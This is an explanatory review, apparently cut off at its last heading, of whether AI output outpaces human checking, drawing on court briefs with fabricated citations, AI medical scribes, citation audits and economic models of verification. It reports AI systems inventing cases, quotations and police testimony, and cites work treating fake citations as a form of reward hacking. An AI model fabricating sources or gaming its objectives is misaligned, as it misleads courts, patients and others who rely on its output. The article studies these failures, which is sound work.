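# Is AI deployed faster than its output can be checked? Evidence from law, medicine, news, science and software

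## What checking AI output involves

Generative AI systems, which produce text, code or images on request, now draft court filings, notes of medical consultations, answers to search queries, research papers and a lot of software. The drafts read fluently whether or not they are right, so someone has to check them before anyone acts on them. AI has made drafting much faster, but checking still depends largely on people's time, and whether it has kept up is disputed.

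The use of AI in law has grown quickly. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year, and a later one that put organisation-wide use at roughly 40% in 2026. In a sample of 1,600 complaints from US federal civil cases, the rate at which detection software flagged AI-generated text rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Such software makes mistakes, but they are unlikely to explain all of a rise that large.

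A verification layer is any step that can stop a wrong output before it does harm. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a shared system that would record what scientists verify during their ordinary reading. Most fields have several layers, run by different people. The developer tests the model, the buyer evaluates the product, a second AI system may check the draft, a professional signs it, the recipient reads it, and occasionally someone audits a batch of old documents. An escaped error is one that gets past all of these layers and reaches the person who relies on the output.

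### Kinds of error

The opening brief in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, contained most of the possible kinds of error. Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, had sued the property owners she worked for over unpaid wages and commissions, and lost. AI tools had made up 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in her lawyer's brief. APTA's *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025), a handout from the American Public Transportation Association, reproduces the opinion in which the judges went through the brief's errors.

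Fabrication means presenting as real something that does not exist. The brief cited a case, *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual*, that appears to be invented. AI can fabricate facts as well as citations. In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

Misstatement means describing something real incorrectly. Noland's brief cited *Schimmel v. Levin*, a real 2011 decision, for an explanation of why the law discourages repeated motions for summary judgment (requests to decide a case without a trial), but *Schimmel* does not mention summary judgment.

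An omission is something the output should include but doesn't, such as the one appellate decision that binds the court hearing the case. Williams reports that a New York judge called such omissions a major problem with AI-generated filings.

These errors take different amounts of work to find. A checker can find an invented case by searching a legal database, but has to read the real case to find a misstatement of it. An omission leaves nothing in the draft to look up, and Williams argues that the only way to find one is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. This slightly overstates the problem, since a judge who knows the area may notice at once that a leading case is missing, though only by drawing on knowledge from outside the draft.

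Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the citation errors they found in real court filings into five kinds: a case that does not exist, a name and a reference that belong to different cases, a wrong page number, an altered quotation, and a ruling that does not support the point. In one of their examples of a wrong page number, the citation gave page 511 instead of page 514.

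### One brief, six checks

Before releasing a model, a developer typically runs it on sets of questions with known answers and calculates an average score. The California Court of Appeal (2025), in its *Noland* opinion, quoted a press report that OpenAI's newest models in spring 2025 had hallucinated (made things up) "30–50% of the time" in the company's own tests. Such a figure is a good reason for caution, but a reader cannot use it to tell which two of the 23 quotations in that case were genuine. It also may not apply to other work. LegalBench, a public set of 162 legal reasoning tasks, tests skills such as identifying the type of a contract clause. Williams points out that this does not measure how often a model gets a brief wrong.

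**The buyer's evaluation.** A law firm or court can try a tool on its own kind of work, which the developer cannot easily do. Williams argues that these pilots tend to leave no lasting record and that nobody shares the results. When the technology division of New York's courts approves an AI product, it confirms only that the product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task. Noland's lawyer seems not to have evaluated his tool at all, since he told the court he had not known that generative AI often invents legal sources.

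The lawyer wrote a first draft, had ChatGPT "enhance" it, and ran the result through other AI platforms to check for errors. In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, identifies those platforms as Claude, Gemini and Grok, and concludes that AI cannot verify AI.

A program that checks a legal draft can look up its quotations if it has access to a case database. Without that access, it can only judge whether they sound right. Liu and colleagues built checkers with database access, and their best one reliably caught non-existent cases and mismatched names. It did much worse on small errors such as wrong page numbers, of which it found 52.8% with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

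The lawyer who signs a brief can check it against more than any earlier checker could, because the lawyer has both the cited cases and the client's file, but this helps only if the lawyer looks at them. Noland's lawyer admitted to the California Court of Appeal that he had not read the AI-enhanced briefs before filing them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware federal case in which local counsel said he had received a filing with AI errors at the last minute, but took responsibility for them anyway. A signature establishes who is responsible for a document, but it is weaker evidence that anyone read it closely. Under a model rule that New York judges may adopt, a signature certifies careful review. Williams objects that it can certify only that a review took place, since nobody has measured how well such reviews work.

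Some checking falls to the people who receive a document. Opposing counsel has good reason to doubt a brief and can read the cases it cites, but may still miss fabrications. In *Noland*, opposing counsel answered the brief's arguments on their merits and apparently learned of the fabrications from the court, according to Proskauer's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P* (2025), a law firm's note on the case. The judges found that the quoted words were not in the cited cases and fined the lawyer who filed the brief $10,000. Recipients usually cannot tell how much of a document came from a machine, and they have to spend their own time checking it. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that studies of AI and productivity count the time the writer saves but leave out the time that judges, teachers, clients and colleagues spend on checking and correction.

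An auditor who reviews many documents after the event can see patterns that no single reader could. Liu and colleagues combined their own research with public datasets and identified over 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations, and the number grew from year to year. Such a count comes too late for the parties in those cases, and it misses any fabrication that nobody noticed or looked for.

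### Quick checks and slow ones

Some work is very hard to produce but trivial to check. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but confirming a correct answer takes a split second. Code with good tests comes fairly close to this. A programmer runs the tests and often learns within seconds or minutes whether the program returns the right values for the inputs they cover.

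A treatment plan is much harder to check. A doctor can compare it with clinical guidelines right away, but may not learn for months whether it was right for this patient, and by then other things in the patient's life will have changed.

The time before reality shows whether an output was right is the feedback delay. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call it feedback latency, and their range runs from milliseconds for a compiler error (a fault that the computer reports when it translates a program) to years for a venture capital investment. They build it into a formula for the cost of verifying a task:

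cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the expert's wage, t is the feedback delay and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A long delay raises the cost even if the expert spends little time on the check, because someone remains liable for any undiscovered error until the feedback arrives. Experience lowers the cost because an experienced expert can often predict the outcome. But experienced experts also charge more, and the saving disappears if their wages rise faster than their speed.

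Delay and effort often vary separately, although the formula treats them as moving together. Noland's appeal began in July 2023 and ended in September 2025, yet searching a legal database for *Goldstine* would have taken minutes. Long delays do the most damage where no quick check exists. They also slow learning. A doctor who hears about a bad plan a year later has probably accepted many more drafts from the same tool by then.

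Even when there is no wait for results, checking can be slow because of the work it takes. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, describes what a reader must do to judge whether a scientific paper's claims hold: identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, and assess whether the evidence supports the claims. Each new reader must repeat this work.

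Catalini and colleagues think chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to catch on because a person can check them in seconds. This explanation fits images and code better than chat, since people ask chatbots many medical and legal questions whose answers they cannot check quickly, or at all.

### How deployment can outrun checking

Checking can fall behind in three ways, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

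When people run out of time to check outputs, coverage, the share of outputs that are checked at all, falls. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), an economic model of the problem, gives an example in which software can do a fifth of the checking at any volume and people have time for half of the rest. Coverage is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If output doubles and the staff does not grow, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and coverage falls to 40%. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* calls the backlog of unresolved claims "verification debt". In software, Murray describes systems that write more code than any individual can realistically audit, and companies that often ship it anyway, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an MIT Sloan article on the work of Catalini and colleagues.

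Records may not show that reviewers have too little time. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people who can detect and address anomalies to oversee high-risk systems. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) observes that such rules assume reviewers can scrutinise any volume of output, and argues that review becomes nominal once volume stays above capacity. Reviewers may still sign every document at that point, so recorded coverage would be 100%.

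In other cases people carry out the check but miss the error. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a check detects among those it examines. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two major computer science conferences, contained at least two likely hallucinated references. All had passed peer review. Doubling the number of reviewers might not have helped much if none of them looked up the references. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants, can lower catch rates further.

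Finally, an organisation can start using a product before anyone has properly tested it on the task it will be used for, so nobody knows how much checking its output needs. The American Bar Association tells lawyers to match their checking to the tool and the task, but, as Williams notes, the New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. In a 2026 survey of in-house legal leaders, 83% could not measure whether their spending on AI was working. Test results can also become outdated, because a model's performance can change while its name stays the same. Catalini and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms to deploy early, since the firm keeps the gains and other people bear part of the risk. Their argument is a theoretical model and does not measure how often firms behave this way.

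The concern is the ratio of output to effective checking, which can worsen even while the tools improve. This does not assume that AI does the work worse than people do. *Execution and Evaluation* states that a falling share of checked output does not imply that AI output is intrinsically less reliable.

Human work was never fully checked either. Ma points out that unreliable papers existed long before AI, and that journals coped partly because a plausible paper took expertise and a lot of time to write, which kept the numbers down. AI has made plausible papers easier to write without, in Ma's view, making them comparably easier to verify. But AI can also help with checking. Liu and colleagues' AI checker found several citation errors in briefs that lawyers had filed with state supreme courts before language models came into use.

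## How unchecked errors grow with volume

Coverage and catch rate together determine how many errors get past a check. If an AI system produces N outputs and a share e of them is wrong, there are N × e wrong outputs. With coverage k and catch rate r, reviewers stop a share k × r of them. The rest escape:

E = N × e × (1 − k × r)

E is a count of wrong outputs, so a document with three mistakes adds one to it. Reviewers with H hours who need t hours per check can check H / t outputs, so coverage, k, is H / (N × t), or 1 if they have time to check everything.

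### Better drafts, more escaped errors

Suppose an office uses AI to draft 1,000 documents a month, and 10% of them are wrong. The reviewers have 500 hours and spend half an hour on each document, so they have just enough time to read everything. If they catch 80% of the 100 wrong documents, they miss the other 20.

The office then switches to a better model. Only 5% of drafts are now wrong, but the office produces 4,000 a month with the same staff. The reviewers still read 1,000, so coverage falls to 25%. They see 50 of the 200 wrong drafts and catch 40, so 160 go out uncorrected. That is eight times as many as before, even though the error rate in drafts has halved. The share of documents that go out wrong has doubled from 2% to 4%, so a client who receives a single document is twice as likely to get a wrong one.

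To hold escaped errors at 20, the reviewers would have to catch 180 of the 200 wrong documents, so k × r would have to be 0.9. Their catch rate is only 0.8, so 40 errors would escape even if the office hired enough people to read all 4,000 documents. Without new staff, the error rate would have to fall to 0.625%, a sixteenth of its original level, to offset a fourfold rise in volume. Once the reviewers run out of time, each extra document adds as many escaped errors, on average, as it would in an office with no reviewers.

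The office may not notice any of this, because its reviewers now log 40 errors a month, down from 80, which looks like progress. *Flow-by-Flow* argues more generally that institutions can respond only to the errors they detect, while undetected errors increase with volume.

The reviewers could instead read all 4,000 documents for seven and a half minutes each. How well this works depends on how quickly they find errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how to measure the time AI saves, uses a curve from search theory on which the first minutes of looking find the most and later minutes find progressively less. If half an hour catches 80% of errors, then on that curve seven and a half minutes catches about 33%, and 134 errors escape, compared with 160 when reviewers read a quarter of the documents properly. Skimming everything would do worse than reading a quarter if a reviewer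 needed the first five minutes to open the right files. There is also some evidence that hurrying makes checking worse. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners whose promotions cut their time per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

Choosing which documents to read helps more. If the office could sort its documents so that the quarter people read contained half of the wrong ones, reviewers would catch 80 and the other 120 would go undetected.

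If volume keeps growing, hiring more reviewers only delays overload. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that when review work grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity once delays overload by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the work by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. To prevent overload, capacity must keep growing at the same percentage rate as the work. Volume can rise sharply. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. But sustained growth of 30% a year is an assumption. The argument also leaves out work that a machine can check and work with a natural limit, such as a hospital's diagnoses, which can't greatly exceed its number of patients.

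### Which tasks anyone can afford to check

The office in the example had already decided to use AI. Catalini and colleagues start earlier, by asking which tasks firms will give to AI and which of those anyone can afford to check. Their model has five steps.

1. Each task has a cost to automate. This is the difficulty of the task divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, where difficulty means roughly how much someone would have to measure to do the task well. More computing power lowers the cost of every task at once.
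2. Each task also has a cost to verify, given by the formula in the previous section for wage, feedback delay and experience.
3. A firm automates a task if the machine costs less than a person's wage. The share of tasks that pass this test is what the model calls agent measurability.
4. A firm can afford to verify a task if the check costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety on that task. The share that passes is human measurability.
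5. The verifiable share consists of the tasks that pass both tests. The measurability gap is agent measurability minus human measurability.

An economy of 100 equal tasks makes this easier to follow. Suppose AI can do 60 of them more cheaply than people, people can afford to check 50, and 30 tasks are on both lists. The tasks then fall into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
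|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: 30 tasks | Runaway Risk Zone: 30 tasks |
| **Costly to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: 20 tasks | Pure Tacit Zone: 20 tasks |

The verifiable share is 30% and the gap is 60 − 50, or 10 points. The gap understates the danger here, since 30 tasks are cheap to automate but too costly to verify. The 20 artisan tasks, which people can check but machines can't yet do cheaply, offset 20 of them in the calculation. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the gap can even be negative while risky tasks exist. The size of the Runaway Risk Zone is a better measure of the danger.

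Their examples of safe automation include predicting protein structures and writing mathematical proofs, where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the machine reached it. Their example of a risky task is corporate strategy, where an AI system can produce plans that improve the quarterly figures, but the real result may not appear for years.

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row of the table to the top. If AI could do all 100 tasks cheaply and people could still afford to check 50, the two zones in the top row, safe and risky automation, would each grow by 20 tasks to 50. The model becomes much bleaker only if we add the claim that people will become less able to check AI's work as firms automate the junior work through which experts learn.

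Catalini and colleagues then calculate the harm by multiplying the amount of AI labour in use by the share of it that nobody verifies and by how far AI systems have drifted from what people want. They call the product a "Trojan Horse" externality, meaning a hidden harm to outsiders. Their formula has almost the same form as the one for escaped errors, but it leaves out the catch rate for human checks. The model is too optimistic in treating verified work as safe, since the office's reviewers missed a fifth of the wrong documents they read.

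All of this is theoretical. MIT Sloan's press release *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes it as a working paper. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate how many real tasks lie in each zone, so the model can explain how checking might fall behind but can't establish that it has.

### Why skipping the check can pay

A firm compares the cost of a check with the harm it would suffer without one. Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a check takes half an hour, and each missed error does $2,000 of damage. If 5% of documents contain an error and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, each check catches 0.04 errors on average and prevents $80 of damage. The check costs $30, so it is worthwhile for society as a whole. But if the firm bears only a quarter of the damage, and clients and others bear the rest, each check saves it only $20, so it loses $10 by checking.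 Checking would save the firm money only if it bore more than 37.5% of the damage.

Catalini and colleagues derive the general result that as a firm's share of the harm from unchecked errors approaches zero, its most profitable level of spending on verification falls to the lowest feasible level. By the same calculation, a firm that bears some of the harm, for example because a court can make it pay, will spend more on verification as it uses more AI.

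Two other pressures also discourage firms from checking. Checking produces tools and knowledge of failures that competitors can use for free, so each firm has a reason to leave it to others. And if buyers can't tell whether work has been checked, they won't pay extra for checking, so a careful firm has higher costs than its rivals but can't charge more.

Reviewing AI output can also remove most of the speedup. In OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from professional tasks, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task. GPT-5, a 2025 model, took about 4.5 minutes to draft an answer, and an expert took 109 minutes to review one. A firm that used the drafts unread would work about 90 times faster than the expert. Lijo calculates that reviewing every draft reduces this to at most 3.6 times faster, assuming no draft needs fixing. Even a model that produced drafts instantly would raise that limit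 to only 3.7.

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute calls the time spent checking AI drafts a "verification tax", which has to be subtracted from the time saved in drafting to find the real gain. Frey expects gains where outputs are easy to evaluate, as in a large study of customer support where an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%. Where correctness is hard to observe, checking can take more time than drafting with AI saves. People are probably most tempted to skip the check in those jobs, because a thorough check takes the most time and missed errors take longest to show.

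### How far the assumptions hold

**Human time limits verification.** According to the MIT Sloan press release, biology fixes the time a person needs to check AI's work. In the model itself, however, more experience or faster feedback lowers the cost of checking. In *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, a Farsight interview, Catalini compares the tools he has in mind to a pilot's cockpit, which summarises a complicated machine and draws attention to anything unusual.

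AI systems can do some of the checking themselves at a low absolute cost. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, a leading model wrote the notes for 250 consultations at a cost of $2.50, and AI checking cost $26.78. Checking cost more than ten times as much as writing, but only about 11 cents a consultation, which would pay for six to seven seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour. When a small model on a local device wrote most of the notes, the cost of writing fell to $0.73, but the cost of checking rose to $50.31 because the drafts needed more rounds of correction.

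*VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how hard AI-written misinformation is to check, found a similar pattern when AI did both the writing and the checking. An article by Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost 1.4 cents to generate and 17.9 cents to fact-check with an AI agent. For the cheapest models, checking cost more than 100 times as much as generating. Web searches accounted for about two-thirds of the checking cost on average. At these prices, an office could still afford to check every document. Human time remains the limit where AI checks aren't good enough, or where a person has to take responsibility. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that when a person is responsible, someone must still verify the AI checker, or that person is approving work that nobody accountable has reviewed.

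The model assumes that unverified AI labour adds nothing to production, which is hard to accept as a general rule. Of the 3,000 documents that nobody read in the office example, 2,850 were correct, and most of those were presumably useful. If each correct document saves an hour, the unread documents are worth having as long as each error takes less than 19 hours to fix on average (2,850 hours saved divided by 150 errors). That seems likely for routine letters but is plainly false for drug doses or bridge calculations. In those cases the model's assumption is close to the truth, because nobody can safely use a result without knowing whether it is correct.

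**AI checkers may share the blind spots of the AI they check.** If training data led one model to make an error, a second model trained on similar data may miss it. Catalini and colleagues represent this with a penalty, which they assume is much greater than 1 but do not estimate. In the formula for escaped errors, a shared blind spot means a lower catch rate, but even a low catch rate can be useful if the checker reads every document. An AI checker that read all 4,000 documents would need to catch only 20% of the wrong ones to match the 40 that the human reviewers caught. At 50%, it would catch 100. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the correct documents, the reviewers would have 290 documents to look at, which would take 145 of their 500 hours. Tests of AI checkers are therefore more informative than a general worry about shared blind spots. That worry is most serious if the office dismisses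 its reviewers because the checker reports few problems.

A checker with no shared blind spots can still fail when genuine results are rare. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) call this the contamination trap in *NOVA*, a mathematical study of AI systems that generate candidate discoveries and keep the ones a verifier accepts. Suppose a system generates 10,000 candidates and its verifier catches 99% of the invalid ones. Early on, 1,000 candidates might be new and valid, and the verifier would also let through 90 of the 9,000 invalid ones. Later, once the system has found the easy discoveries, perhaps 20 candidates are new and valid. About 100 invalid ones still get through, so false discoveries outnumber real ones by five to one even though the catch rate hasn't changed. To stay useful, the verifier would have to improve as discoveries became harder to find.

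### When checking isn't worth it

The main objection to this arithmetic is that not everything needs checking. People don't proofread every message they send, and the output of a sufficiently reliable AI system may not need checking either. *Flow-by-Flow* replies that where errors do severe or irreversible harm, the total number of failures matters more than the rate, so a lower error rate is not enough if volume grows faster than the rate falls. That seems right for errors that build up in a shared record, such as the scientific literature, but less convincing where each document serves a different person who would otherwise have gone without one.

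Lijo calculates how low a draft's error rate must be before checking it takes more time than it saves. In the example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to sort out if the reviewer misses it, so finding it early saves 590 minutes. The chance of finding an error in the first minute of checking is about one-fifth of the draft's error rate. That minute therefore saves more time than it takes only if one-fifth of the error rate, times 590, is more than 1, which means an error rate above about 0.85%.

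Above the threshold in Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the error rate and has as much time as necessary keeps checking until only 0.85% of documents go out wrong, then stops because further checking isn't worth the effort. A better AI system makes this reviewer faster but doesn't make the finished documents more accurate until the system's own error rate drops below 0.85%. The number of documents that go out wrong therefore still grows in proportion to volume, from eight or nine in 1,000 to 34 in 4,000, even though nobody is careless or short of time. This result depends on the search curve that Lijo assumes, and it doesn't hold if a reviewer can finish checking everything.

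### What a sample can show

To skip checks sensibly, someone has to know the error rate, which is usually estimated from a random sample. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the chance that 300 random outputs are all correct is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 random outputs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is under 1%. In general, finding no errors in n random outputs puts the rate below about 3/n with the same confidence, a rule that Lijo takes from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

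The advantage of sampling is that the work doesn't grow with volume. The same 300 checks support the same claim about 4,000 documents or 4 million. At half an hour each, they take 150 hours, which the office can spare. Catalini and colleagues expect verification to move from exhaustive review to sampling and automated tests because expert time can't grow as fast as AI output.

Checking for rare harms requires far larger samples. Showing that an error happens less than once in 10,000 outputs takes about 30,000 outputs without that error. Checking them would take 15,000 hours, or all of the office's reviewing time for 30 months. A developer with millions of outputs and an automatic test could do this, but a hospital checking treatment plans for fatal mistakes probably could not, and it would also have to wait for the patients' outcomes.

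Lijo applied the rule to an AI system that drafts short financial briefs from company filings. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 briefs without an error, which puts its error rate below 2.1%. At the costs set for the experiment, checking every figure was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong, so the review wasn't justified. The evidence is a little weaker than 140 briefs would suggest because they came from only 20 sets of filings, and Lijo calls it generous to count them as independent.

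The rule also holds only if the auditor catches every error in the sample. An auditor who catches 80% of errors and finds none in 300 outputs can claim only that the error rate is under 1.25%, and one who never notices omissions can't tell how often they occur. The sample must also come from the same kind of task as the outputs the estimate is applied to, and each new version of the model needs a new sample.

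Checking a sample of documents helps estimate how common errors are, but it does not catch errors in the rest. If an office produces 100,000 documents and finds no errors in a random sample of 300, nearly 1,000 of the others could still be wrong and would be released. If the sample does contain errors, the office can hold back the remaining documents and read them before release, but this takes up the reviewing time that sampling was meant to save.

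## Why published error rates disagree

The calculations above assumed an error rate, but published rates vary widely, even for one kind of work. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study AI summaries of medical texts, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between AI systems, but a lot of it can come from how researchers count errors.

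### Counts of caught errors

Some of the best-known figures are counts, not rates. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court decisions that found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. The total rose from about 712 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 2,184 in October 2026, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Charlotin doesn't try to track all fake citations or all use of AI in court, so there is no denominator for calculating a rate.

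A count like this can rise because AI makes more errors, because more people use it, or because judges get better at spotting fabrications. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-drafted briefs in one year, 5% of them cite a fake case, and judges notice a fifth of those. That makes 100 decisions. The next year lawyers file 40,000 such briefs, only 2.5% cite a fake case, and judges notice two-fifths of those. That makes 400 decisions, four times as many, even though the error rate has halved.

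Something similar may have happened in real courts. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models, each of which had been the free default in ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025, and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations the models produced. The share that were fake, or that paired one case's name with another's reference, fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The number of court filings containing such citations kept growing even while the models' error rate was falling.

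### Per citation, per document, per person

The 6.57% error rate is per citation, but lawyers file whole documents. If GPT-5.1 wrote briefs with 20 citations each and the errors fell at random, 74% of the briefs would contain at least one bad citation, compared with 22% at GPT-4o's rate. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document, so comparing rates per citation understates the increase in documents that need correcting.

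The low end of the medical range probably has a similar explanation. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites the same 1.47% from a study in which 50 doctors reviewed 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. In that study, the figure is the share of sentences that contain a hallucination. If errors were scattered at random, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one.

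For a regular user, the relevant measure may be the chance of an error over months of use. If a tool gets 1% of answers wrong, someone who asks it hundreds of questions will very probably receive at least one wrong answer. A search engine with the same error rate would produce ten million wrong answers for every billion searches.

### What counts as wrong, and on which questions

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and classified 5,140 of the legal provisions they cited. Of these, 1.6% didn't exist and another 45.2% were real but didn't support the claim. The error rate is therefore 1.6% if only fabrications count as errors, and 46.8% if every citation a lawyer can't use counts. Both figures are correct, so a vendor and a critic could each quote the one they prefer.

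Refusals also affect the figure. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that the share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half the time. If a model declines half of all requests, and 10% of its responses, including refusals, contain a fabrication, then about 20% of its actual answers contain one. Declining may well be right, but a user who needs references will want to know how often the model declines as well as how often it fabricates.

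Differences in error rates between models are often real. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested models on Thai law, using the same questions and standard for all of them and requiring them to cite from memory. Thirteen proprietary models invented almost no citations, while the small open model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53% of the sections it cited. A citation fabrication rate for "AI" is almost meaningless without the model's name.

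Benchmark questions may also be harder or stranger than the ones people normally ask. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to open-weight models, a third of them about sources that don't exist. With no special instructions, 55% of answers about nonexistent sources contained a fabricated citation, compared with 16% of answers about well-known real sources. Among models trained to follow instructions, asking for at least two academic citations also raised the share of answers with a fabrication from 34% to 74%. These models were older and far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the percentages don't carry over to current products. But any benchmark's average depends on its mix of questions and how they are asked, and few benchmarks match the work of a particular office.

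### The same notes under two instructions

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues measured how much an error rate depends on what reviewers are told to look for. They used three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note, to write up 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations. Claude Opus 5 then searched the notes for possible errors, from invented patient names to examinations that never took place. It found 1,295 suspected errors in a sample of 115 notes.

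Next, Claude Opus 5 judged every suspected error against the full note and transcript under two different instructions. The strict instruction was to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to, or if the model was uncertain. The lenient one was to confirm anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if minor. The model, the evidence and the settings stayed the same. Fox and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 apply the strict instruction, and used a third model to break ties between the two.

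| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The share of notes judged faulty was 28% under the strict panel and 97% under the lenient reviewer. They disagreed, for example, about text under the wrong heading, where the panel confirmed 4.3% of the suspected errors and the lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5%. A strict reviewer can defend not counting such text as an error because the information is still in the note, but a doctor would probably want to move it.

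Neither figure is the true rate. The headline result, that about one note in three contains an error, comes from applying the strict standard to all 565 notes. Some evidence suggests that clinicians are less forgiving than the strict panel. Two clinicians reviewed 13 suspected errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 genuine. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown.

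The share of faulty notes also depended on which consultations were used. Under the strict standard, it ranged from 13.5% for one set of scripted scenarios to 43.4% for recorded consultations between British clinicians and actors.

Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, and he and his co-authors build AI evaluation tools commercially, so they have an interest in persuading buyers that an error rate is worthless without a well-documented evaluation. However, they used none of their own products in the measurements, and they published their prompts and the reviewers' verdicts so others can repeat the test. Scribe vendors, who have different interests, have reported similar effects. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor whose rate of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once reasonable clinical inferences no longer counted as hallucinations. Another vendor found errors in 24.4% of its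 notes with an automated reviewer and in 6.2% with unaided clinicians.

### When the measurement itself is wrong

Fox's reviewers disagreed about real features of the notes, but an audit can also report errors that don't exist. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about large language models were "phantoms" that led to no real work. After a reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown, İlter rechecked the data. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

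The first audit took its citations from the text of PDF files, where spaces often disappear. When the space between a valid identifier and the web address after it was missing, the combined link did not work, and the program recorded the citation as fake. It also mistook fragments of tables for references, and it found no citations at all in 16 of the 50 papers. All 939 items it flagged as fake were false alarms. Of these, 208 matched no reference in the papers' source files, and none of the rest were fabricated. The audit also missed all 13 fabricated citations, nine of them in papers it had failed to read.

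For the second audit, İlter used the source files and separated references that a search had failed to find from those the program had been unable to check. İlter then went through the 326 doubtful references with help from Claude. No second person confirmed those verdicts, and İlter didn't assess whether the cited works support the claims, so the 0.14% rate covers only fabrication. The 13 fabrications were in four papers, which is a rate of 8% per paper. If they had been scattered at random, they would have appeared in about 11 papers, so someone who knew only the rate per reference would have badly overestimated the number of affected papers.

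İlter's 0.14% doesn't contradict the much higher rates for biomedical references. İlter measured the rate of escaped errors, those still in papers that authors had finished and posted after whatever checking they did. The biomedical study measured the output error rate of models producing references on request.

Some citations can't be classified as real or fabricated. Naboulsi searched for academic and medical citations in large open indexes and for legal ones in CourtListener, a free but incomplete collection of US court opinions, then had an AI model with web search examine the unclear cases. This left 9.37% of the legal citations (1,524 of 16,263) uncheckable, compared with 0.10% of the academic and 0.15% of the medical ones. Naboulsi counted 31.3% of the legal citations and 50.1% of the academic ones as fabricated. If all the uncheckable legal citations were fake, the legal figure would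 rise to 40.7%, which is still lower than the academic figure but cuts the gap by about half.

Even that comparison is shaky, because the AI judge couldn't search CourtListener and may have accepted some citations after confirming only that a case of that name existed. The share of citations it labelled fabricated also rose from 37% in the first stretch of the run to 49% in the second, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. Naboulsi could not find out why, and treats the differences between conditions as more reliable than the absolute rates.

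### Compared with people

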